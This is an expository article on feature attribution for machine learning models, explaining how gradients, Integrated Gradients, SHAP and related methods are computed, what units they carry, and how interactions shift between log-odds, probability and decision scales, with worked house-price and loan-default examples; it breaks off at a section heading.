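# Units and interaction effects in feature attribution for machine learning models

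## What is a feature attribution and how is it computed?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that assign each input, or feature, of a trained model a number meant to measure how much it contributed to one prediction. Features can be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). People use attributions to check models and to justify their outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that when a network diagnoses a condition from a scan, a doctor can use attributions to see which part of the image led to the result. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives the example of a model that scores the sentiment of a paragraph, where attributions can reveal that the score depends on words connoting a person's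 race, gender or religion.

"Feature attribution" is a narrower term than "explanation". In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use it only for splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. They distinguish it from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. They say most attribution methods support a causal reading only under assumptions that users rarely state.

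### A linear model by hand

A model here is a function f that takes the features x₁, …, xₙ of one case and returns a score, a single number such as a price or a probability. A classifier with many classes returns one score per class, so the user has to choose which score to explain.

Suppose a linear model prices houses in dollars by the rule

price = 40,000 + 3,000 × area − 1,000 × age + 10,000 × bathrooms,

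with area in square metres and age in years. The houses in the data average 100 square metres, 30 years and 1.5 bathrooms, so the average predicted price is 325,000. A house of 120 square metres that is 10 years old and has one bathroom comes out at 400,000. The attributions have to account for the difference of 75,000, and in a linear model there is an obvious way to do it: multiply each coefficient by the distance between the feature's value and its mean.

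| Feature | Coefficient | This house | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3,000 | 120 | 100 | +60,000 |
| Age | −1,000 | 10 | 30 | +20,000 |
| Bathrooms | 10,000 | 1 | 1.5 | −5,000 |
| Sum | | | | +75,000 |

Age has a negative coefficient but a positive attribution, because this house is younger than average. It also has fewer bathrooms than average, so bathrooms get a negative attribution despite their positive coefficient. The coefficients are the same for every house, but an attribution depends on how a particular house compares with a reference. The table uses the average house as the reference. One could instead use a single chosen input, or average over a background distribution of inputs.

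In symbols, the rule is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where φᵢ is the attribution, wᵢ the coefficient and μᵢ the mean. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive it for linear models with independent features and credit it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko; *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same formula. In stating the rule, Lundberg and Lee mistakenly give the intercept as the constant to which the attributions are added. For the house, that would give 40,000 + 75,000 = 115,000, which is far from its price. The constant has to be the average prediction, 325,000, which they use as their "base value" elsewhere in the paper.

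That the attributions sum to the score minus its value at the reference is the property of completeness:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(reference).

Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) similarly explains that because the attributions account for the entire change in the score, one can read each of them as a portion of that change. Sundararajan and colleagues add that completeness matters most when someone uses the score as a number, for example to estimate an insurance premium, and less when they use only the top label.

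Completeness fixes only the total, however. An attribution that gave all 75,000 to age and nothing to area or bathrooms would also be complete. Hardly anyone would defend that split in a linear model, since each feature's effect does not depend on the other features. When the model is nonlinear, several splits are defensible, and the methods below differ in how they choose among them.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

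For a model that one can differentiate, the cheapest attribution is the plain gradient at the input,

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

which tells how fast the score changes when feature i moves slightly from its present value. In the house model it is just the coefficient: 3,000 for area, whether the house is a cottage or a mansion.

Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the value of the feature:

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

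This version gives what the feature's whole value would contribute if the local rate held all the way down to zero. The idea comes from linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values when they debug a linear model's prediction. For the house, the products are 360,000 for area, −10,000 for age and 10,000 for the bathroom. They sum to 360,000, the price minus the intercept. So this version also has a reference, a brand-new house with no area and no bathrooms, though nobody chose it deliberately.

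Both methods use only the slope at the input, which is a serious weakness when the model is curved. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The score climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the feature an attribution of zero, even though it alone raised the score from 0 to 1. They consider this a violation of sensitivity, the basic requirement that a feature receive a nonzero attribution if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and have different scores.

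Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x instead of reading it off at the end:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. Their product is the part of the change in the score that came through feature i as all features moved together at a constant pace. For images, the baseline may be an all-black picture; for text, it may be a vector of zeros in place of each token's numerical representation. In the ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the feature changes by 2, so the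 attribution is 1, which equals the change in the score.

Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. At every point on the line, the score's rate of change is a sum of n terms, one per feature, each a partial derivative times that feature's distance. Integrating the sum gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, software approximates the integral with a finite sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report needing between 20 and 300 gradient computations. The house model's slope is constant, so Integrated Gradients with the average house as baseline returns exactly the attributions in the table.

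Any other smooth path between the same endpoints would also give a complete attribution, but usually with a different split. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies the straight line by proving that it is the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles in the function and have the same value as each other in both the baseline and the input. The paper acknowledges a precedent in economics, a 1974 rule by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley for dividing the cost of a joint project among its users. The Google team applied this rule to deep networks in 2017. The attributions depend only on the function that the network computes, so two networks with different internal structures receive identical attributions if they give the same output for every input.

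### The Shapley value

The other main method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". When it is applied to a model, the features are the players and the score is the payoff.

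This requires a value function, a rule v(S) that gives the score when only the features in the set S are known or present. It equals the ordinary score f(x) when all features are present and the score at the reference when none are. Most models cannot run with gaps in their input, so for the sets in between one must choose how to fill in the absent features. The simplest rule inserts the reference values. Others average over background data, either ignoring what the known features imply about the missing ones (a marginal value function) or taking it into account (a conditional one).

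Take a second price model with two yes-or-no features, a lakeside plot (feature 1) and a boathouse (feature 2), and a reference house that has neither. The model gives these four values:

- v(none) = 300,000
- v(1) = 360,000, lakeside only
- v(2) = 310,000, boathouse only
- v(12) = 400,000, both

The two features can be added in either order. If the lakeside plot comes first, it adds 60,000 and the boathouse then adds 40,000. If the boathouse comes first, it adds 10,000 and the lakeside plot then adds 90,000. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each order, which is (60,000 + 90,000)/2 = 75,000 for the lakeside plot and (10,000 + 40,000)/2 = 25,000 for the boathouse. The two values sum to 100,000, the difference between the full score and the reference.

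With n features there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and grouping them by which features came earlier gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, what it adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order. For three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member and 1/3 for the set with two, so the formula leans towards the situations in which a feature arrives very early or very late.

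The justification for this particular average is that it alone satisfies a short list of axioms. In words:

- *Efficiency*: the attributions sum to the score minus its value at the reference.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same attribution.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

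Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom also covers dummy players. It requires that any group of players that by itself determines every payoff receive the whole payoff, so a player outside the group gets nothing. Uniqueness requires all the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping any two of symmetry, dummy and additivity but dropping the third allows other ways of dividing the total. The axioms specify how to divide a given v but not how to choose v, a choice that Sarpong and Commey regard as often the most consequential decision in the procedure.

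Exact computation quickly becomes impractical because it needs v for all 2ⁿ sets, which is already more than a million with 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had addressed this by sampling before Lundberg and Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. SHAP's value function is the model's expected score given the known features, and the 2017 paper introduced faster approximations, including a weighted linear regression that works for any model. Its theoretical results also did much to organise the field. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They also showed that the Shapley values are the only descriptions of this form that satisfy local accuracy, give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions stay the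 same or grow.

### Joint effects

In the lakeside example the boathouse is worth 10,000 on a dry plot and 40,000 by the water. The gap between those two figures is the interaction, and one can compute it from the four values as a double difference:

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = 400,000 − 360,000 − 310,000 + 300,000 = 30,000.

The interaction effect is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, measured on a stated scale (dollars) and from a stated reference (a house with neither feature). Dhamdhere and colleagues define it the same way for any two features i and j added to any set T of features already present. They explain that it is zero when i and j do not interact, because j then adds the same amount whether or not i is present.

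In the linear model, area and age do not interact. Starting from the average house, the prediction is 325,000 with neither feature changed, 385,000 with only area changed, 345,000 with only age changed and 405,000 with both changed. The double difference is 405,000 − 385,000 − 345,000 + 325,000 = 0. Each feature in such a model contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so there is nothing to average. *Shapley Sets* (2023) contrasts two formulas, X₁ + X₂ + X₃ and X₁ + 2X₂X₃. In the second, raising either X₂ or X₃ from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 adds nothing, but raising both adds 2. The pair's whole effect is therefore interaction, while X₁ interacts with neither. Correlated data can create joint effects even under the first formula if the value function uses known features to estimate unknown ones.

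Interactions can be negative. If either of two features is enough to raise a score from 0 to 1, the double difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) interprets a negative sign as redundancy and a positive sign as joint information. Its example of joint information is latitude and longitude, which together give an exact position that neither gives alone.

Complete methods can divide such effects differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 when the features go from 0 in the baseline to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 in the input. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, along which x₁ is always the smaller feature, so it gives x₁ the entire 1 and x₂ nothing. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because neither can raise the score while the other stays at 0. Sundararajan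 and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

Any attribution raises two questions. The first is what unit and zero point the number has. The same 120 square metres came out as 3,000, 360,000 and 60,000 above, and each figure is correct for the method that produced it. The second is where joint effects go when a method reports only one number per feature. The lakeside plot's 75,000 includes 15,000 that the model would not have added without the boathouse, but a reader cannot tell this from the total alone.

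## In what units is an attribution measured?

The unit of an attribution follows from its formula. In the house model, the score is in dollars and floor area is in square metres. The gradient divides a change in score by a change in area, so its unit is dollars per square metre. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by an area, which gives dollars. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by a change in area, so it is also in dollars. The Shapley value is in dollars too, because it averages differences between scores. For a classifier, logits or probabilities take the place of dollars, depending on which score the user explains.

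The word "attribution" does not identify a unit, because papers apply it to different quantities. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which compares methods on synthetic images and climate data, describes the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity and uses "attribution" only for methods that estimate each feature's contribution to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the word for both sensitivity and contribution. In a linear model, it calls the coefficient a global attribution and the coefficient times the feature's value a local one.

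LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs around one input and reports the coefficients, whose units depend on how the user encoded the features. If floor area is entered in square metres, its coefficient is in dollars per square metre. If it is entered as a number of standard deviations from the mean, the coefficient is in dollars per standard deviation. If it is entered as a yes-or-no variable, such as "larger than 110 square metres", the coefficient is in dollars. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) cites a result that when the original model is linear, LIME's expected coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives.

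Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records how much the model's loss, its measure of prediction error, increases. The result is in units of loss. For a model that predicts house prices in dollars, these are squared dollars if the loss is mean squared error and dollars if it is mean absolute error. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature across the whole dataset, so it cannot explain why the model predicted $400,000 for one house.

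Sobol indices and Shapley effects attribute the variance of a model's output over many inputs to its features. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that if the features are independent and their contributions add up, a feature's Shapley importance is the variance of its own term. If the output is a price in dollars, these attributions are in squared dollars, and dividing them by the total variance gives unitless shares.

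The table shows each method applied to floor area in the house model. The calculations assume standard deviations of 40 square metres for area, 20 years for age and 0.6 for bathrooms. They also assume that the three features vary independently, that area is normally distributed and that the model's errors are unrelated to area.

| Method | Unit | Result for floor area | If area is in square feet |
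|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | output per input unit | $3,000 per m² | $279 per ft² |
| Gradient times input | output | $360,000 | same |
| Integrated Gradients | output | $60,000 | same |
| SHAP | output | $60,000 | same |
| LIME | output per unit of the encoded input | depends on the encoding | changes if area goes in as measured |
| Coefficient times standard deviation | output per standard deviation | $120,000 | same |
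| Permutation importance (mean squared error) | loss | 28.8 billion squared dollars | same |
| Sobol index or Shapley effect | none (share of variance) | 97% | same |
| Mean absolute SHAP (average size over all houses) | output | about $96,000 | same |
| Heatmap divided by its largest value | none | 1.00 | same |

The last row describes a common way of displaying attributions. "Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods" divides every value in its climate heatmaps by the map's largest absolute value, and *ExSum* (2022) mentions the range from −1 to 1 as typical of normalised explanations. For the house, dividing by the largest value turns attributions of +60,000, +20,000 and −5,000 dollars into 1.00, 0.33 and −0.08. This preserves the ratios between features but removes the dollar scale, so the sum of 1.25 no longer equals any difference in price. A model of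 garden sheds with attributions of 600, 200 and −50 dollars would produce the same three values.

The loss of a shared scale matters when a reader compares two maps. The climate study explains a network that counts atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in weather maps. One set of heatmaps explains why the network chose the class "two or more", and another explains why it gave "none" a low probability. The two sets show roughly the same patterns with opposite signs. Because each map has its own scale, the colours don't show whether the wind features lowered one score as much as they raised the other.

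### Changing the unit of an input

A square metre is 10.76 square feet. If a surveyor records floor area in square feet, the coefficient must be 3,000/10.76 = 279 dollars per square foot for the model to predict the same prices. The house has 1,292 square feet and the average house 1,076. Multiplying the difference of 215 square feet by 279 gives 60,000 dollars, apart from rounding. The attribution is the same as before, although the coefficient is smaller by a factor of 10.76.

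Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance and list it among their axioms. It requires that attributions stay the same when a feature xᵢ is replaced with cxᵢ + d, the model is adjusted to return the same scores, and the baseline is converted in the same way. The usual argument for the axiom is that the choice of unit is arbitrary. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives the example that converting between pounds and kilograms should not reduce a feature's attribution.

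Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because the conversion multiplies the feature's change from baseline to input by c and divides the slope by c, so their product stays the same. The constant d cancels because it is in both the baseline and input values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves invariance in this way for a class of methods that includes the Shapley value and the Aumann-Shapley rule, from which Integrated Gradients comes.

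Gradient times input passes the test for square feet but fails it for temperature, because temperature scales also differ in where zero lies. Suppose a model of electricity demand adds 3 megawatts for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, gradient times input gives 60 megawatts. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 68 degrees and the slope is 1.67 megawatts per degree, so the product is 113 megawatts. In kelvin it is 879. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 10 °C gives 30 megawatts on all three scales if the baseline is converted too. If software fills the baseline with zeros instead, Integrated Gradients gives 60 megawatts in Celsius and 113 in Fahrenheit, because zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius but −17.8 °C in Fahrenheit.

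"Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods" demonstrates the problem on a network that decides whether square or circular frames cover more of an image. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. The gradient and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave similar heatmaps before and after. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave very different ones. The frames' pixels now had the value 0, so both methods had to assign them zero attribution, and the heatmaps highlighted the frames' outlines instead.

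A shifted zero can also distort comparisons between features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that differences in how methods quantify effects can change heatmaps, bar plots and feature rankings. Its test case is the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₁ and X₂ both have a standard deviation of 1 but have means of 0 and 2. For the formula itself, the gradient is 1 for both features, and attributions measured from the mean have the same distribution for both. But the average absolute value of gradient times input is about 0.8 for X₁ and 2.0 for X₂, a difference due entirely to where zero falls on the scale of X₂.

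Invariance for Integrated Gradients covers only conversions of the form cxᵢ + d. Take a score of x₁ × x₂ with both features going from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature one half. Now record the first feature as its square, u = x₁², as when a dataset lists the area of a square plot instead of the length of its side. The score becomes √u × x₂ and every prediction is the same as before, but the straight line from baseline to input now passes through different points. The attributions become

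IG(u) = ∫₀¹ (√α / 2) dα = 1/3 and IG(x₂) = ∫₀¹ √α dα = 2/3.

The Shapley value still gives one half each. It uses the model's score only where each feature has either its actual or its reference value, and a one-to-one recoding does not change those scores. "On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs" shows that Shapley shares of variance also do not change under any invertible transformation of the inputs. With Integrated Gradients, by contrast, storing income as its logarithm can change the split even if the predictions are identical.

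### Comparing features on different scales

The gradients in the house model are 3,000 dollars per square metre, −1,000 dollars per year and 10,000 dollars per bathroom. Ranked by absolute size, bathrooms come first, area second and age third. Measuring area in square feet reduces its gradient to 279, which puts it below age. Measuring it in blocks of ten square metres raises its gradient to 30,000, which puts it above bathrooms. The model is the same each time, so none of these rankings shows which feature matters most to it. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives a real example, a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height, in which the slope is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile.

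Ranking features by gradient therefore requires choosing how large a step in one feature counts as equal to a step in another. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, explains this with an invented regression in which each weekly apple lowers a person's yearly visits to the doctor by 1.5 and each weekly orange lowers them by 0.25. An apple has the larger effect per piece. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar buys either two apples, which save 3 visits, or twenty oranges, which save 5. Both comparisons make sense because each uses a common unit, a piece of fruit or a dollar. King then adds a third variable, the person's opinion of doctors on a scale from 1 to 10, with a coefficient of 2. Opinions and apples have no common unit, so comparing this coefficient with the 1.5 for apples is meaningless.

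The gradient is still a reasonable measure of a rate, and Potyka and colleagues argue that it is the right choice for differentiable models with continuous features. They prove that if scores must be proportional to the change in output when a feature changes, a method either agrees with the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the model. They also require that when a feature has a positive score, increasing it raises the output. SHAP violates this requirement even in the house model, where each extra year lowers the price but the house's age has an attribution of +20,000. The theorem supports using the gradient to measure the effect of a small change, but it does not make an effect per year comparable to an effect per bathroom.

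Standardising is the usual way to choose a common step. It measures each feature in standard deviations, which multiplies each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. In the house model this gives 120,000 dollars for area, −20,000 for age and 6,000 for bathrooms, so age now outranks bathrooms. Regression software often also divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, which removes the dollar units but keeps the order.

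Statisticians have objected to this for decades. King's main complaint is that a standardised coefficient mixes the relationship between two variables with the spread of one of them in the sample. His example has three observations, with x equal to 2, 4 and 4 and y equal to 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. A fourth observation, x = 20 and y = 9.5, falls on the fitted line, so the slope remains 0.25. But the standard deviation of x rises from about 1.2 to 8.4, and the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98. In the same year Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, rejected such coefficients as measures of effect in epidemiology. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* still argues against using them to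 compare effects within or across studies.

The same thing happens with house prices. With the same model, in a town of near-identical terraced houses where floor area has a standard deviation of only 5 square metres, the standardised effect of area falls from 120,000 to 15,000 dollars, below that of age.

Gelman replies that people often want to know about a typical change. He recommends dividing numeric features by two standard deviations, so that a coefficient compares a low value with a high one. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two standard deviations equal the full change from no to yes, which makes the two kinds of feature comparable. In his regression of Americans' party identification, the coefficient for being Black is −0.98 and the coefficient for parents' party is 0.49 per point on its scale. After rescaling, the first is still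 −0.98 but the second is 1.66, because two standard deviations of parents' party cover much more than one point.

Gelman grants that standardising does not make coefficients comparable between datasets or turn them into causal effects. He also mentions Bring's objection that standardising uses a feature's spread over the whole sample, whereas a coefficient describes a change with the other features held fixed. In real data, large houses tend to have more bathrooms, so floor area varies less among houses with the same number of bathrooms than overall. King allows standardising for some attitude scales and psychological measures, if the researcher justifies it variable by variable. He later accepted, in a reply to a critic, that standardised coefficients can yield some useful information (King, 1991, *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*). Gelman and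 King therefore disagree less than they seem to. A standardised coefficient reasonably describes how a model behaves in a particular population, but it misleads when read as a property of the model alone.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, so one can compare features within a single prediction without standardising. To rank features for a model as a whole, the SHAP software takes the absolute value of each feature's attributions, averages over the dataset and sorts the results. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning developers and found that all used such rankings.

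King's objection applies again when attributions are averaged. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's mean absolute attribution is |wᵢ| times its average distance from its mean. For a normal distribution, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, so mean absolute SHAP is about 0.8 times the standardised effect. For area, this gives about 96,000 dollars in the original data and 12,000 dollars in the town of terraces.

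Averaging also hides how a feature's influence is distributed. Suppose a swimming pool adds 100,000 dollars to the predicted price of a house, and one house in ten has a pool. The pool's attribution is +90,000 for a house that has one and −10,000 for each of the others, so its mean absolute value is (90,000 + 9 × 10,000)/10 = 18,000. A corner plot that adds 36,000 and occurs in half of all houses has an attribution of +18,000 or −18,000, so its mean absolute value is also 18,000. The two features tie in the global ranking, although the pool adds nearly three times as much where it is present. Taking absolute values also removes the signs, so completeness no longer holds. For the single house in the first section, the absolute attributions add up to 85,000 dollars instead of 75,000.

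Okeson and colleagues found such effects in a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gain ranked third with a mean absolute attribution of 0.73, while weekly working hours had 0.43. But capital gain was among the three most influential features for only 20 percent of people, compared with 34 percent for working hours. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution), because a few people had unusually high losses.

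They then showed seven of the developers several rankings side by side: by mean, by range, by range without outliers and by how often a feature was in the top three. Five of the seven discussed looking for features whose rank changed between lists, either to debug the model or to learn more about it. Participants became less sure that they understood the model, which the researchers counted as a success, though some worried that comparing lists would take too much time. Seven people are too few to show that developers would make better decisions with the extra rankings, but the census figures alone show that a high mean does not imply a feature is important for most people.

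### What a sum in dollars means

The best argument for leaving attributions in the score's own unit is that readers can check and add them. The house's 60,000, 20,000 and −5,000 must come to 75,000, and a reader who knows house prices can judge whether 60,000 for 20 extra square metres is plausible. Readers can also add the figures for area and bathrooms to get 55,000 for the size of the house, but they can't add 3,000 dollars per square metre to 10,000 dollars per bathroom because the units differ.

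But even when attributions add up to an amount in dollars, each one is not necessarily the dollar effect of changing that feature. The house's single bathroom has an attribution of −5,000, whereas adding a second would raise the predicted price by 10,000. The attribution compares one bathroom with an average of 1.5, and a builder cannot add half a bathroom. In the lakeside example, the boathouse's Shapley value is 25,000, but tearing it down would lower the prediction by 40,000, and building one on a plot without a lake would raise it by 10,000.

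These attributions are also changes in a predicted price, and the market may react differently. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, study this gap in models that decide how much of each stock to hold. Ordinary SHAP values for such a model are in units of portfolio weight, whereas investors care about returns after trading costs. Some signals had little influence on the weights but caused a lot of trading. A signal could also improve returns before costs but reduce them after costs.

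Liang and colleagues therefore converted the attributions from weights, through trading volume and costs, to the net Sharpe ratio (average return after costs divided by its volatility). They then used attributions from earlier periods to strengthen or weaken each signal in later trading. For a neural network strategy tested on data from 2006 to 2024, the net Sharpe ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.83 while average daily turnover fell from 26.7 to 13.0 percent. The converted attributions were useful for trading because the researchers had modelled the steps between the network's output and the investor's return, including costs.

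## Does it matter whether the output is a logit, a probability or a decision?

A model that predicts a price has one obvious output to explain, but a classifier has several. Suppose a bank uses a logistic model to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. The model adds up its terms in log-odds and converts the sum η into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−η). The bank then turns the probability into a decision, for example by rejecting everyone whose risk is 50 percent or more. A higher sum always means a higher probability and never a more lenient decision, but the three outputs give different attributions and interactions.

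### One model on several scales

Suppose the model has two yes-or-no features, a missed payment in the past year (feature 1) and a recent job loss (feature 2). Each adds 2 to the log-odds, and a borrower with neither has log-odds of −4. The table also includes the logarithm of the probability, which researchers often use as the score for language models.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability | Decision (reject = 1) |
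|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0 |
| Missed payment | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Job loss | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 2 | 0.241 | 1.66 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 | +1 |

The last row is the double difference from the first section. In probability it is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28. So in the same model, the two features do not interact in log-odds, reinforce each other in probability and partly duplicate each other in log-probability.

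The interaction in probability also depends on the starting log-odds. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to a borrower's log-odds. If the log-odds start at 0, the probabilities are 0.5 with neither feature, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both, so the interaction is −0.28. If they start at −2, the probabilities are 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881, and the interaction is exactly zero.

The reason is the S-shape of the logistic curve, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steepest at one half. When the risk is low, a missed payment moves the borrower to a steeper part of the curve, where job loss has a larger effect. When the risk is high, it moves the borrower to a flatter part. For continuous features with log-odds coefficients β₁ and β₂ and no product term, one can calculate how much the effect of x₁ on the probability changes as x₂ increases:

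∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂ = β₁β₂ × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If both coefficients are positive, this is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it.

Converting log-odds to probabilities can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose a borrower starts at log-odds of 0, each feature adds 2, and having both adds an extra 1. The log-odds are 0 with neither feature, 2 with either one alone and 5 with both, so the interaction is +1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.993, and the interaction in probability is 0.993 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.27. A positive coefficient on a product term in a logistic model therefore does not mean that the features reinforce each other in probability.

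### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The 0.28 interaction is removable because the effects are additive in log-odds.

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, demonstrates a removable interaction by simulating 1,000 observations in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two features plus noise. Regressing the logarithm on the features and their product gives the product a coefficient of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Regressing the outcome itself on the same terms gives the product a coefficient of 7.4, which is eleven times its standard error and larger than either feature's coefficient.

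The choice of scale can affect policy. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in people exposed to smoking, asbestos, both or neither. Relative to a risk of 1 for people with neither exposure, the estimated risk was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos alone and 43.1 for both. If the effects multiplied, the joint risk would be 21.7 × 10.2 = 221. The observed 43.1 is lower, so the two exposures interact negatively on a logarithmic scale. If the effects added, the joint risk would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. The observed risk is higher than this, but not by a statistically significant amount.

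The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to help them stop smoking. The additive scale is the relevant one for this question because it shows how many cases of cancer the programme would prevent. Since the data were consistent with additive effects, Berrington de González and Cox conclude that the programme is not necessary. This conclusion is rather firm given how uncertain the figures are. Smoking adds 32.9 to the estimated risk for people exposed to asbestos and 20.7 for others, and the confidence interval for the joint risk runs from 20 to 89.

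Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the scale. In a British study of over a million women that Berrington de González and Cox also cite, one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54 percent higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33 percent lower risk in obese women. An increasing transformation preserves the order of the risks, so the therapy will still have opposite effects in the two groups.

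An increasing transformation of the score can remove the interaction between two yes-or-no features if, and only if, each feature consistently raises the score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, whether the other feature is absent or present. No such transformation exists for a score that is 1 when exactly one feature is present, because each feature raises the score when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. The same is true of a score that is 1 only when both are present, because each feature raises the score only when the other is present. With more than two features, consistent directions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. For example, no increasing transformation makes the score additive if feature 1 raises it more than feature 2 does when each is added alone, but less than feature 2 does when feature 3 is present.

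By this test, the interaction of 30,000 dollars between the lakeside plot and the boathouse is removable, because each raises the price whether or not the other is present. But taking the logarithm of the price still leaves an interaction of 0.07. Removing the interaction with a power of the price requires a power of roughly −5.4, which isn't a unit people budget in. Berrington de González and Cox warn against achieving additivity on a scale that people can't interpret. They also advise against counting only unremovable interactions as real, since researchers would then overlook many important ones.

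If an interaction between two features is unremovable, the effect of one feature depends on the other whatever the output's unit. A removable interaction disappears in some unit, and it may come entirely from the final conversion to a probability, in which case the model may contain no term that combines the features.

### Shapley values of one model for three outputs

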